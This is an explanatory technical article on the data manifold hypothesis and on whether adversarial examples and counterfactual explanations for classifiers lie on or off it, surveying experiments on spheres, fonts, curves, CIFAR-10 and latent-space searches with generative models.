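# Keeping adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations on the data manifold

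## What the data manifold is and why a search leaves it

Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are inputs that a program finds by altering a real input until a classifier changes its decision. Researchers use adversarial examples to expose a classifier's mistakes, and counterfactual explanations to tell a person what would have led to a different outcome. Both kinds of search tend to end at inputs unlike any that occur in practice, where the classifier's output means little. Real data lie on or near a thin part of the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold, and the usual remedy is to confine the search to it.

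A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, usually by computing a score or probability for each. The input is a list of numbers. For a loan applicant, these might be age, income and the number of open loans; for a small greyscale picture, they are the brightness values of the pixels. The input space is the set of all lists the classifier can process, including lists that don't describe anything real. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and nearly every point in that space looks like television static. The data distribution describes how likely different inputs are to occur in practice. Nobody knows it exactly, but developers have a sample from it, the training data. They fit the classifier by adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until its answers on the sample mostly match the correct ones.

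### The manifold hypothesis

In its simplest form, the manifold hypothesis is that data in a space of D dimensions lie on an unknown surface, or submanifold, of lower dimension (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, 2024). For example, a curve drawn on a sheet of paper is a one-dimensional manifold in a two-dimensional space. The manifold's dimension, called the intrinsic dimension, is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs can vary. There are two informal reasons to think natural images fit the hypothesis. Choosing pixel values at random would practically never produce a natural image, so natural images are sparse. A natural image can also always be deformed slightly to give another one, so natural images form something smooth rather than a scatter of isolated points. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*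 (2013) attributes the low dimension to physical constraints. For example, pictures of one solid object may vary only with the lighting and the camera view.

Each picture in a well-known set of 698 pictures of a face sculpture has 4,096 pixels, but only three things changed between shots: two coordinates of the camera and one of the light. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports estimates of the set's dimension from eight statistical methods. Six were between 3.5 and 5.9, and the other two were 10 and 26. For handwritten images of the digit 1, which specialists believe to have between 8 and 11 dimensions, the estimates ranged from 8 to 85. The dimension is clearly far below the number of pixels, but its exact value is uncertain. A search confined to "the manifold" therefore uses an estimated manifold, which is the approximation of the data manifold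 given by a fitted model, a set of neighbours or a list of rules.

*Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) also notes that machine learning does not use "manifold" in the rigorous mathematical sense. The data may not lie on a single manifold. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) describes earlier evidence from Brown and colleagues that images of different classes lie on disconnected manifolds, whose dimensions differ from class to class. If so, a search that must end in another class has to cross a gap that contains no data.

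The support of the data is the set of inputs that can occur, and the density measures how concentrated the data are around a given point. A loan applicant aged 97 is rare but possible, and so lies in the support at low density. An applicant aged 20 with fifteen years of full-time employment is impossible, although each number is ordinary on its own. The distinction is awkward under the strict form of the hypothesis, because a surface has no volume, so data lying exactly on it have no density in the ordinary sense. A common relaxation, which Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues mention, is that most of the data concentrate near a manifold, which suits real measurements because they contain noise. An off-manifold input is then unlike any input the data-generating process produces, even if it is numerically close to a real one.

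### Two searches with nearly the same objective

An adversarial example is an input altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although its true label has not changed. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) require that a change δ to an input x make the classifier's top class for x + δ differ from the correct class of x, and that the size of δ stay below a small budget ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Other attacks, which *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls minimum-norm attacks, have no fixed budget and search for the smallest change that causes an error.

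A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that receives a different, chosen decision and is shown to the person affected to explain the original decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the idea for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000, and the explanation is that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can use this explanation without understanding how the classifier works.

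To compute such an explanation, Wachter and colleagues reverse the roles in training. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, by solving

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, x′ the candidate, f the classifier's output, y′ the output wanted and d a measure of distance. The squared term penalises a wrong output and d penalises a long journey. The program solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. In the limit this amounts to a simpler statement: minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′.

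A minimum-norm attacker solves the same problem. Wachter and colleagues noticed this and called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also hold that the two are formally equivalent. They say the difference is in meaning, since one can tell a person about a changed income but not about changes to several hundred pixel values. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods from the two fields coincide, and derived upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

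*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) uses a thought experiment to argue that the two concepts differ. A classifier that is right about every input that has a right answer would have no adversarial examples, because nothing fools it, but it would still have counterfactuals. For a drawing of a 3, the counterfactual might be a similar drawing that really is a 9. An adversarial example must keep its true label while the classifier's output changes, whereas a counterfactual's true label may change too, and a good counterfactual usually changes in a way that people recognise as belonging to the new class. This distinction seems right, and it also explains the problem with the search. The objective has no term for the true label, so a program that minimises it has no way to select a real 9 over a 3 with a few altered pixels, and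 the altered 3 is nearer to the original.

The same failure can also occur with tabular data. Wachter and colleagues tried their search on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance test and race, which the data record as 0 or 1. The search returned students whose race was 0.3 or −1.0. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, it proposed a previous grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Dividing each feature's distance by that feature's spread brought the grades back into range, but race still came out fractional unless they set it by hand. Wachter and colleagues concluded that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as it is for it to be close.

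Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, turned that demand into a third line of the problem:

minimise d(x, x′)
subject to f(x′) = y′
and p(x′, y′) ≥ δ

Here p(x′, y′) is the density of the data at x′ together with the target class y′, and δ, which earlier denoted a perturbation, is now the lowest density that the user counts as plausible. In practice, an estimate fitted to examples of the target class replaces p. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) still uses this formulation as its definition and notes that without the density constraint the solution is an adversarial example. An attacker who wants an on-manifold adversarial example, one that is itself a possible real input, can use the same constraint with the density of the original class, because the true label must not change.

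*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lists three criteria that recur in this literature: validity (the classifier gives the intended decision), proximity (the change is small) and plausibility (the result could be a real case). An adversarial perturbation often satisfies validity and proximity.

The density requirement has a drawback, which follows from a theorem of Artelt and Hammer. If a classifier makes no errors on the data distribution, the condition on its output becomes redundant, and every such classifier gets the same plausible counterfactual. The explanation then describes the data and nothing particular to the classifier. Real classifiers make errors, and the person asking for an explanation often wants to know about them. Counterfactuals are therefore also judged on faithfulness, which is whether they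 reflect what the classifier has learned rather than what a separate generative model has learned.

### A two-feature example

Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, once as the applicant declares it (x₁) and once from bank statements (x₂), on a scale where 0 is the average. The two figures nearly agree, so the data lie along the line x₂ = x₁. They spread widely along the line, since incomes differ, and scatter across it with a standard deviation of only 0.05. Applicants with incomes above 1 repay their loans and the others do not. The classifier approves an applicant when this score is above zero:

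score = −4x₁ + 5x₂ − 1

On the line, the score is x₁ − 1, which is the correct rule, even though the weights look odd. The classifier misclassifies some applicants with incomes near 1 because it magnifies small differences between the two figures. It is right about nearly everyone else.

An applicant at (0, 0) has a score of −1 and is refused. The shortest way to a score of zero is in the direction of the weights, (−4, 5). The squared length of that vector is 41, so the search stops at (−4/41, 5/41), or about (−0.10, 0.12), after a distance of 1/√41 ≈ 0.156. This gives the applicant the absurd advice to declare a slightly lower income and bank a slightly higher one. On the line itself, the score reaches zero only at (1, 1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 away, about nine times as far. That point gives the sensible explanation that a higher income would have secured the loan.

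The short route leaves the line at an angle of about 84 degrees and ends 0.155, or 3.1 standard deviations, to one side of it. If the scatter follows a normal curve, about two applicants in a thousand lie that far out. The endpoint is an adversarial example because an applicant there still has an income of about 0 and would not repay. A bound on the density of the target class excludes it, because people who repay have incomes above 1 and almost none are near (−0.10, 0.12).

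A point on the line can still have low density. Far enough along the line, where incomes are enormous, the density is lower than at (−0.10, 0.12), even though the two records of such an income agree perfectly. A density threshold can therefore reject a genuine but rare case.

### Why the cheapest route leaves the data

The score in the example is one of a family, x₁ − 1 + k(x₂ − x₁), with k = 5. On the line, x₂ − x₁ is zero, so k has no effect on the score. With k = ½, the nearest change of decision from (0, 0) is at (1, 1), and the absurd answer disappears. Data exactly on the line could not distinguish between these classifiers, and data with a scatter of 0.05 distinguish between them only weakly. Training determines how fast the score changes along the manifold, where the classes are far apart and a gentle slope is enough to separate them, but it barely constrains the slope across the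 manifold. In the example, the score rises nine times as fast across the line as along it, and a search for the shortest path follows the steep direction.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, worked this out for linear classifiers in general. They consider data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the decision boundary along the thin direction from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. The boundary can therefore lie extremely close to the data with almost no loss of accuracy. In their experiments, the classifier overfitted and the boundary tilted strongly when there was too little regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training.

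*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) explains why ordinary training can leave a network with a steep slope in directions that leave the data. It studies two-layer networks whose training data lie exactly on a flat subspace. The weights start at random values, and each training step changes a unit's weights by a combination of the training inputs. Because those inputs all lie in the subspace, the part of the weights perpendicular to it never changes. When a test input moves off the subspace, the network multiplies that movement by these leftover random weights. Melamed and colleagues prove that a small perpendicular change then flips the decision, provided that the perpendicular directions far outnumber the network's hidden units, and that the same change works on many inputs. Starting from smaller weights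 or adding regularisation weakens the effect. The proof covers only two-layer networks and flat data, but their experiments suggest that deeper networks behave similarly.

In image space, far more directions lead off the data manifold than along it. Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting it to raise the network's confidence until it passed the threshold. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, one measure gave the set a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the class. A second measure gave at least 500, compared with about 20. A set that so nearly fills the space passes close to every image, whatever the image shows. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were harder to fool, as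 this account predicts, though the correlation doesn't establish which causes which.

Some researchers dispute that the nearest errors are unrealistic. Freiesleben argues that inputs very close to a real one are often realistic but absent from the training data, and that meaningless inputs lie further away. Another view, which he traces to Ilyas and colleagues, attributes adversarial examples to patterns that occur in real data and predict the class, but that people do not use. On either view, some errors would remain even if the search were perfectly restricted to the manifold, and their number has to be measured.

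### Generative models

Keeping a search on the data manifold requires an estimate of where the data lie. This estimate most often comes from a generative model, which is fitted to data and can produce new samples resembling them. Most generative models build their output from a latent code, a list of numbers usually much shorter than the input. Four kinds of generative model are common in this field.

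A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an input into a latent code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the code. It is trained to rebuild inputs accurately and to keep the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that decoding a code drawn from that distribution produces a new sample.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random codes into samples, against a second network that is trained to distinguish those samples from real data. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that a GAN has no encoder, so finding the code for a given image requires a separate procedure called inversion.

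A normalizing flow turns random noise into data through exactly reversible steps, so it can calculate the density of any input. Its latent code has as many numbers as the input. In the continuous version, a learned velocity field moves each point from noise to data.

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to data over many small steps. To generate a sample, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

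Generative models differ in how well they can represent a thin manifold. According to a survey by Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, diffusion models and some GANs can do so. VAEs and normalizing flows fit the data by maximising a density over the whole input space, or a bound on it, and the survey proves that such densities become numerically unstable when the data have a low intrinsic dimension. A VAE's decoder does map short codes onto a low-dimensional surface, but *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) points out that autoencoders' latent spaces can contain "holes", codes that don't decode to anything realistic.

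## Establishing whether a model's errors lie on or off the manifold

Finding out whether a classifier's errors lie on the data manifold requires knowing where the manifold is, and nobody knows this for photographs or loan records. The most reliable evidence therefore comes from artificial data generated by a known formula. A researcher can run two searches from the same starting input, one that may change any number in the input and one restricted to inputs the formula can produce. The researcher then computes the true label of each result and compares how often each search finds an error and how close the errors are to the starting input.

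The lender in the two-feature example can make both on-manifold and off-manifold errors. Its classifier uses the score −4x₁ + 5x₂ − 1 and is right everywhere on the line x₂ = x₁. Suppose training on too few applicants had instead produced a constant term of −0.8. The score on the line is then x₁ − 0.8, and the classifier wrongly approves everyone with an income between 0.8 and 1. An applicant at (0.7, 0.7) has a score of −0.1 and is rightly refused. A search along the line reaches approval at (0.8, 0.8), 0.14 away, and every point from there to (1, 1) is an on-manifold adversarial example. Beyond (1, 1) the applicant would repay, so the search has to recompute the true label at each step. A search that can leave the line reaches approval at a distance of only 0.1/√41 ≈ 0.016.

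More training data would move the threshold from 0.8 towards 1 and remove the errors on the line. It would do little to reduce the steep slope across the line, which the data barely constrain.

### Errors on two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a classifier to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space a point was on. One sphere had radius 1 and the other radius 1.3. The classifier, a network with two hidden layers, was trained on 50 million random points and made no errors on 20 million new ones.

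They then searched for errors on the spheres themselves. Each step moved a point slightly in the direction that most increased the network's loss, which measures how wrong its output is, and then rescaled the point to its original distance from the center. This kept the point on its sphere, so its true label could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at a mean distance of 0.18. The closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. A typical point was therefore much closer to an error than to any other data point, yet errors were so rare that 20 million random samples contained none.

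A simpler network shows how this can happen. After a rotation of the axes, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

and assigns the point to the outer sphere if the result is positive. It is right about every point exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, more than 300 coefficients fell outside that range, and 20 million random points again produced no errors. A random point has its length spread over all the coordinates, so the coefficients that are too large and too small average out. A search can instead move the point until most of its length is in a few coordinates with bad coefficients. With 50 million training points, the same network reached a perfect solution with no errors to find.

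Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any classifier of these data. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, and d the mean distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error. Then, in n dimensions, d is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value below which a share q of a standard normal distribution lies. The proof fixes this only up to a constant factor, but simulations on actual spheres match the formula as written. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and √500 is 22.4, so the nearest error is on average at most about 0.10 away.

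The argument uses a known geometric result that, among all error sets of a given size, a cap (the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut) stays furthest from the other points. In high dimensions, each coordinate of a random point follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n, here 0.045. A cap holding 1% of the sphere therefore begins only 2.33 × 0.045 ≈ 0.10 above the equator, and nearly all points lie close to the equator.

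Pushing the errors further away requires a much lower error rate. To double the distance to 0.21, the classifier would have to lower its error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. An error rate of 1 in 10 million allows a distance of about 0.23, so the measured 0.18 is what one would expect from a very accurate network.

This result refuted the claim that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold, but it is weaker evidence about images. The spheres occupy 499 of 500 dimensions, whereas image manifolds are estimated to have tens of dimensions. In 20 dimensions, the same formula would allow a distance of roughly 0.52 to the nearest error at a 1% error rate, and the search in the experiments found no errors below 100 dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues also tested MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They constructed an error set that contained 1% of the images, and the mean distance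 to the nearest error was 6.59. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, it was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits does not force errors to be that close, so the network's vulnerability must have another cause.

### Measuring how far adversarial examples leave the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured the distance directly. They built a data set called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which a program shifts, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. The program acts as an exact decoder: it turns a short list of settings z into a picture dec(z), and the manifold consists of all the pictures it can draw. For an adversarial example x̃, the researchers adjusted the settings to find the closest such picture,

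ẑ = argmin ‖dec(z) − x̃‖

and took ‖x̃ − dec(ẑ)‖ as the distance from the manifold.

For ordinary adversarial examples, found by changing pixels freely, the closest picture on the manifold was almost always the original. The distance from the manifold therefore equalled the full length of the change, which means the change was almost perpendicular to the manifold.

EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, has no known decoder, so Stutz and colleagues took the 50 nearest neighbours of the adversarial example and drew the direction from the test picture to each of them. They calculated that, again, combinations of these directions could reproduce almost none of the change between the test picture and the adversarial example.

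The right angle is weaker evidence than it appears, because even a purely random change to a 784-pixel picture would on average have about √(1 − 50/784), or 97%, of its length outside any fixed set of 50 directions. The measurements establish that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but not that the classifier is unusually sensitive in the directions that leave it. Stutz and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for that sensitivity. If training has made the loss nearly constant along the manifold around an input, its gradient has no component along the manifold, and a search that follows the gradient must start at a right angle to the manifold.

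They then searched on the manifold by varying the settings of the known program for FONTS and the latent codes of generative models for EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Using a separate model for each class kept the true label fixed. These searches also found errors, though with more difficulty. The changes were recognisable, such as a missing tail on a handwritten 8.

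Stutz and colleagues trained networks on sets of 250 to 40,000 pictures. As the training set grew and test error fell, the on-manifold search succeeded less often. The link was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated pictures resembled real errors less closely. The success of the ordinary search hardly depended on test error, although it did depend on the training method. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the kind of mistakes on new data that a test set samples at random. In the lender's case, more data corrects the threshold but doesn't change the slope across the line.

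More recent measurements on photographs also suggest that some errors lie off the manifold. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 photographs from CIFAR-10 and searched for the nearest error to each, then for the nearest error in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The training method affected the distance to the decision boundary much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. For an ordinarily trained network, the changes needed to cause an error were hard to see in all 50 directions. Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 run from 9 to 32, according to Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. If these estimates are right, the manifold has at most 32 perpendicular directions at each photograph, so some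 of the errors must lie off it.

### Pictures whose true label a program can compute

Stutz and colleagues and Gilmer and colleagues both assumed that each class has its own separate manifold. Kindermans and Staats (2022) object in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that real classes often meet. For example, some handwritten 1s are indistinguishable from 7s. Separate manifolds leave out the true boundary between the classes, so neither experiment could show whether an error was a blatant mistake or a borderline case.

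Kindermans and Staats generated 60-by-60-pixel pictures of curves and trained a network to detect whether a curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a list of latent numbers and can compute the correct label for any such list. A search can therefore move continuously from one class to the other, and the program recomputes the label at the end. To approximate unlimited data, they trained the network on 66 million pictures.

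The network classified 98.75% of new pictures correctly. The most effective on-manifold search lowered this only to 94.8%. Larger moves along the manifold did less damage, because they often turned a difficult curve into an easy one. An unrestricted search over the pixels, with changes too small to notice easily, lowered accuracy to 12.86%, so nearly all of this network's vulnerability was off the manifold.

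The remaining on-manifold errors also tended to be hard cases. Kindermans and Staats measured a picture's difficulty by how small a change to its latent numbers would change the true answer. The true answer changed within the smallest distance they tried for 53% of the network's ordinary test errors, compared with 6% of all pictures. On-manifold adversarial errors were closer to the true boundary than typical pictures, but not as close as ordinary test errors. Errors from the pixel search occurred at almost any distance from the boundary, including on curves with an obvious crossing.

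As a further check, they trained a network on pictures with random noise added to the pixels, which thickens the manifold until it includes the small changes made by the pixel search. Accuracy under the same attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, so covering the region around the manifold removed about 92% of the successful attacks. Noise training worked less well at a higher resolution of 120 by 120 pixels, where accuracy under attack with the same change per pixel was 88.52%, even though the network was more accurate on clean pictures.

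Haldar and colleagues give a reason for this effect of resolution. For a two-layer network trained until its weights settle, they prove that the change needed to cause an error shrinks as the gap between the dimension of the input space and that of the data grows. If the limit on the change applies to each pixel separately, the change needed approaches zero. The larger gap does not reduce accuracy on real data. In their mathematical model, each cluster of data has a small random offset in every direction. These offsets carry no information about the class, but training builds them into the weights, and an attacker can use those weights to cause errors.

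This differs from Melamed and colleagues' explanation, in which random starting weights remain in directions where the data never vary. Haldar and colleagues argue that those weights become negligible if training continues long enough. Real training stops early, so both mechanisms may contribute.

### Photographs and other data with an unknown manifold

For real photographs, researchers have to estimate the manifold, and whether an error counts as on or off it depends on the estimate. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two estimates in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* to examine how much of a network's vulnerability is due to on-manifold errors.

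One was a generative model, whose latent codes they searched for errors. They compared this search with an ordinary pixel search, on standard networks and on networks given adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples made by changing pixels. The table gives the accuracy under each attack. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10.

| Data | Training | Pixel search | Latent search |
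|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | standard | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | adversarial | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | standard | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | adversarial | 38.9% | 7.2% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold examples fool networks more often than off-manifold ones, but for standard networks their figures support this only on CIFAR-10. The comparison is also uneven because the latent search limited how far the code could move but not how much the picture could change. The results for adversarially trained networks are more informative. Training against changes to pixels gave little protection against changes to the latent code, and vice versa.

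The other estimate allows a fairer comparison. For each class in CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues found the directions in input space along which the training pictures vary most and least. They then restricted the search to either 500 of the first or 500 of the second, with the same limit on the length of the change. Accuracy fell from 92% to 12% when the search used the directions of greatest variation and to 22% with those of least variation. With all 3,072 directions, it fell to about 5%.

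These losses overlap, so they don't show what share of the errors comes from each set of directions. The directions of greatest variation alone account for 80 of the 87 percentage points lost, and the directions of least variation alone account for 70, because the search can fool the network about the same picture using either set. The 12% figure probably also overstates the damage from truly on-manifold changes, because five hundred directions are many more than the estimated dimension of the data, and a straight move along them can leave a curved manifold.

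Xiao and colleagues studied why adversarial training neglects the manifold, using a simplified case in which each class follows a bell-shaped distribution, so that the manifold is known. In this case, the changes that raise the loss most are in the directions in which the data vary least. Adversarial training with a limit on pixel changes therefore focuses on those directions.

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed that a deep network's decision boundary moves close to the data manifold early in training and runs alongside it. Later, the boundary forms shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side. Under this model, the shortest way across the boundary is perpendicular to the manifold, and adversarial training deepens the dimples. The nearest errors of an adversarially trained network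 should therefore lie partly along the manifold, which would explain why they look somewhat like the class the network mistakes them for.

Recent work has added support for the off-manifold explanation, but the explanation remains incomplete. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) cites a theorem by Anders and colleagues showing that a function's values on a smooth manifold place almost no restriction on its gradients in directions that leave the manifold. This generalises the lender's free choice of slope. In trained networks, the network's capacity and the training procedure do constrain these gradients. *GeoDetect* (2026) found that, in models that process images and text together, adversarial changes move the model's internal representation of an image in directions rarely seen with clean images. Salvatore and colleagues note that researchers still don't agree on what explains adversarial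 examples, and that leaving the manifold cannot be the whole cause because models also make errors on it.

The experiments give different answers for different data. On the curves, most errors were off the manifold, and those on it were mostly borderline cases. On the spheres, even a perfectly realistic input could have a clear error close by. Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold errors more easily in networks they had trained on fewer pictures.

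### Choosing a constraint for the purpose

A developer who wants to know how a model will behave in expected use should search on the manifold and check the true label of every result. Such a search finds realistic errors that random testing can miss. On the spheres, every error it found was an input that could occur, yet 20 million random samples contained none of them. The search does not show how often users will meet such errors, so the developer also needs the error rate on a random sample or an estimate of the density around each error found.

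If an attacker can submit any input, the test must search without a manifold constraint, limited only by what the attacker can change. In the experiment with curves, an on-manifold test alone would have suggested an accuracy of 94.8% under attack, but an attacker could have reduced it to 12.86%. An adversarially trained network needs both tests, because a pixel search alone is also misleading. On CIFAR-10, such a network had an accuracy of 50.2% under the pixel search and 8.5% under the latent search.

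Some attackers cannot inspect the target model and have to prepare their examples on a substitute. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that the off-manifold part of a change to the input depends on peculiarities of the substitute and often fails on the target. Keeping the search near the manifold can therefore strengthen such attacks.

An explanation of a decision should normally stay on the manifold. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a model is extrapolating when its inputs are unrealistic, and that an explanation tested on such inputs can seem faithful merely because the model performs badly on them. However, staying on the manifold usually requires a second model of the data, which someone also has to validate.

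The result also depends on which data the constraint describes. In the earlier example, the lender's faulty classifier has its threshold at 0.8, and the refused applicant is at (0.7, 0.7). A search over all realistic applicants returns (0.8, 0.8), the income at which this classifier approves a loan. Anyone who knows that such applicants do not repay can then see the error. A search limited to applicants who resemble those who repaid returns a point at or beyond (1, 1). Following that advice would also get the applicant the loan, but it would require an increase at least three times as large as necessary, and the error would stay hidden.

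## Searching in the latent space of a generative model

To keep a search close to chosen data, a developer can fit a generative model to those data and search over its latent codes instead of over the inputs. Every candidate is then a decoder output. The search would stay on the data manifold if the decoder produced only realistic inputs, but real decoders do this only approximately.

### The procedure

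For an adversarial example, the search has five steps:

1. Fit an encoder and a decoder to real data.
2. Encode the input x as a latent code z.
3. Change z to raise the classifier's loss on the decoded output, while keeping both the change and the new code within fixed bounds.
4. Decode the new code.
5. Check that the classifier is wrong about the result, which requires knowing the result's true label.

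Stutz and colleagues write the middle steps as

max over ζ:  L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y)
subject to |ζᵢ| ≤ η for every i, with z = enc(x)

where ζ is the change to the code, f the classifier, y the true label and L the loss. Their codes had ten numbers, and each number could change by at most η = 0.3. The search took up to 40 gradient steps and stopped as soon as the classifier's answer changed. For the encoder and decoder they used a VAE-GAN, which is a VAE trained, like a GAN, against a second network, called the discriminator.

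The formula uses y as the correct label for the new picture, which is right only if y is still the most probable class under the true data distribution. Nobody can compute that probability for handwriting, so Stutz and colleagues fitted a separate encoder and decoder to each class. A decoder trained only on 8s should produce only 8s, however the code is changed. When they fitted one model to all the classes, some of the new pictures belonged to a different class even after they had reduced η to 0.1.

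They also clipped the codes so that each number of z + ζ stayed between −2 and 2. Training keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so the decoder is rarely trained on values far from zero, and its output there is unreliable. The clip is fairly strict, since about 37% of codes drawn at random from that distribution have at least one of their ten numbers outside the limits.

Despite these precautions, some results were unrealistic. Some letters were misshapen, and the generative model's limited quality was visible in the results on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs.

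### How the decoder filters the gradient

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain why this search ignores most of the classifier's gradient. They studied attackers who use a generative model to reconstruct the faces a classifier was trained on, but the argument applies to any differentiable decoder.

The decoder's Jacobian, J, is a table of slopes with one row for each number in the input and one column for each number in the latent code. Each column is a direction in which the decoder can move its output. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, the chain rule gives

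gradient with respect to z = Jᵀg

Each entry of Jᵀg is the dot product of g with one column of J, so any part of g perpendicular to all the columns contributes nothing. A small step in z along the gradient Jᵀg moves the output by a multiple of JJᵀg, which is a combination of the columns. The output therefore moves tangent to the surface of outputs the decoder can produce.

In the lender example, suppose the decoder turns a single number z into the point (z/√2, z/√2), which is a distance z along the line x₂ = x₁. The gradient of the score is (−4, 5), with length 6.40. Its component along the line is (−4 + 5)/√2 ≈ 0.71, about 11% of the gradient's length. The search can only move along the line, so it ignores the steep slope across it that produced the absurd advice to declare less and bank more. Starting from (0, 0), it reaches approval at (1, 1).

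JJᵀ is a projection onto the surface only if the columns of J are perpendicular and have length one. With the decoder (z, z), the step for the lender would have the same direction but twice the length. When the code has several numbers, unequal columns also change the direction, because the step is weighted towards the changes in the code that most affect the decoder's output. Peng and colleagues therefore computed a set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same directions, and used it to measure the share of the gradient's length that lies along the surface.

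For two ordinarily trained face classifiers, the share was about 0.15 and 0.18. This is only slightly more than for a random vector, which keeps about √(k/d) of its length when the code has k numbers and the input has d. These figures, like the right angles that Stutz and colleagues measured, therefore don't show that the classifiers are unusually sensitive off the manifold. The lender's classifier is a clearer case, because its gradient keeps only 11% of its length, whereas a random direction in the same plane would typically keep about 71%.

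### Early searches on images and text

In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) searched around the code of a given input without using gradients. Their generative model was a GAN, so they had to train a separate network, an inverter, to find the code. They trained it to reconstruct real inputs and to recover random codes from the generator's outputs. The codes had 64 numbers for handwritten digits, 128 for photographs of churches and towers, and 100 for sentences.

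The search drew random latent codes near the original code, 5,000 at a time for images and 100 for text, and decoded them. If none changed the classifier's prediction, it widened the range slightly and drew again. Once at least one did, it returned the successful code nearest to the original. A second version, which started with a wide range and narrowed it, was about four times faster.

The search needs only the classifier's outputs, so Zhao and colleagues could apply it to a random forest, which has no gradient, and to Google Translate. With Google Translate, they looked for English sentences whose German translations omitted a verb. For example, the translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" left out "eating."

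Text is hard to search directly because a word cannot change by a small amount. Zhao and colleagues used an autoencoder to turn sentences into lists of numbers and searched over those instead. The classifiers they tested labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence described a man grilling, so the second, "The man is walking his dog", was a contradiction. The weakest classifier changed its answer when the search altered the second sentence to "The man is walking by the dog", while the strongest changed its answer only when the sentence became "A man is winning a race".

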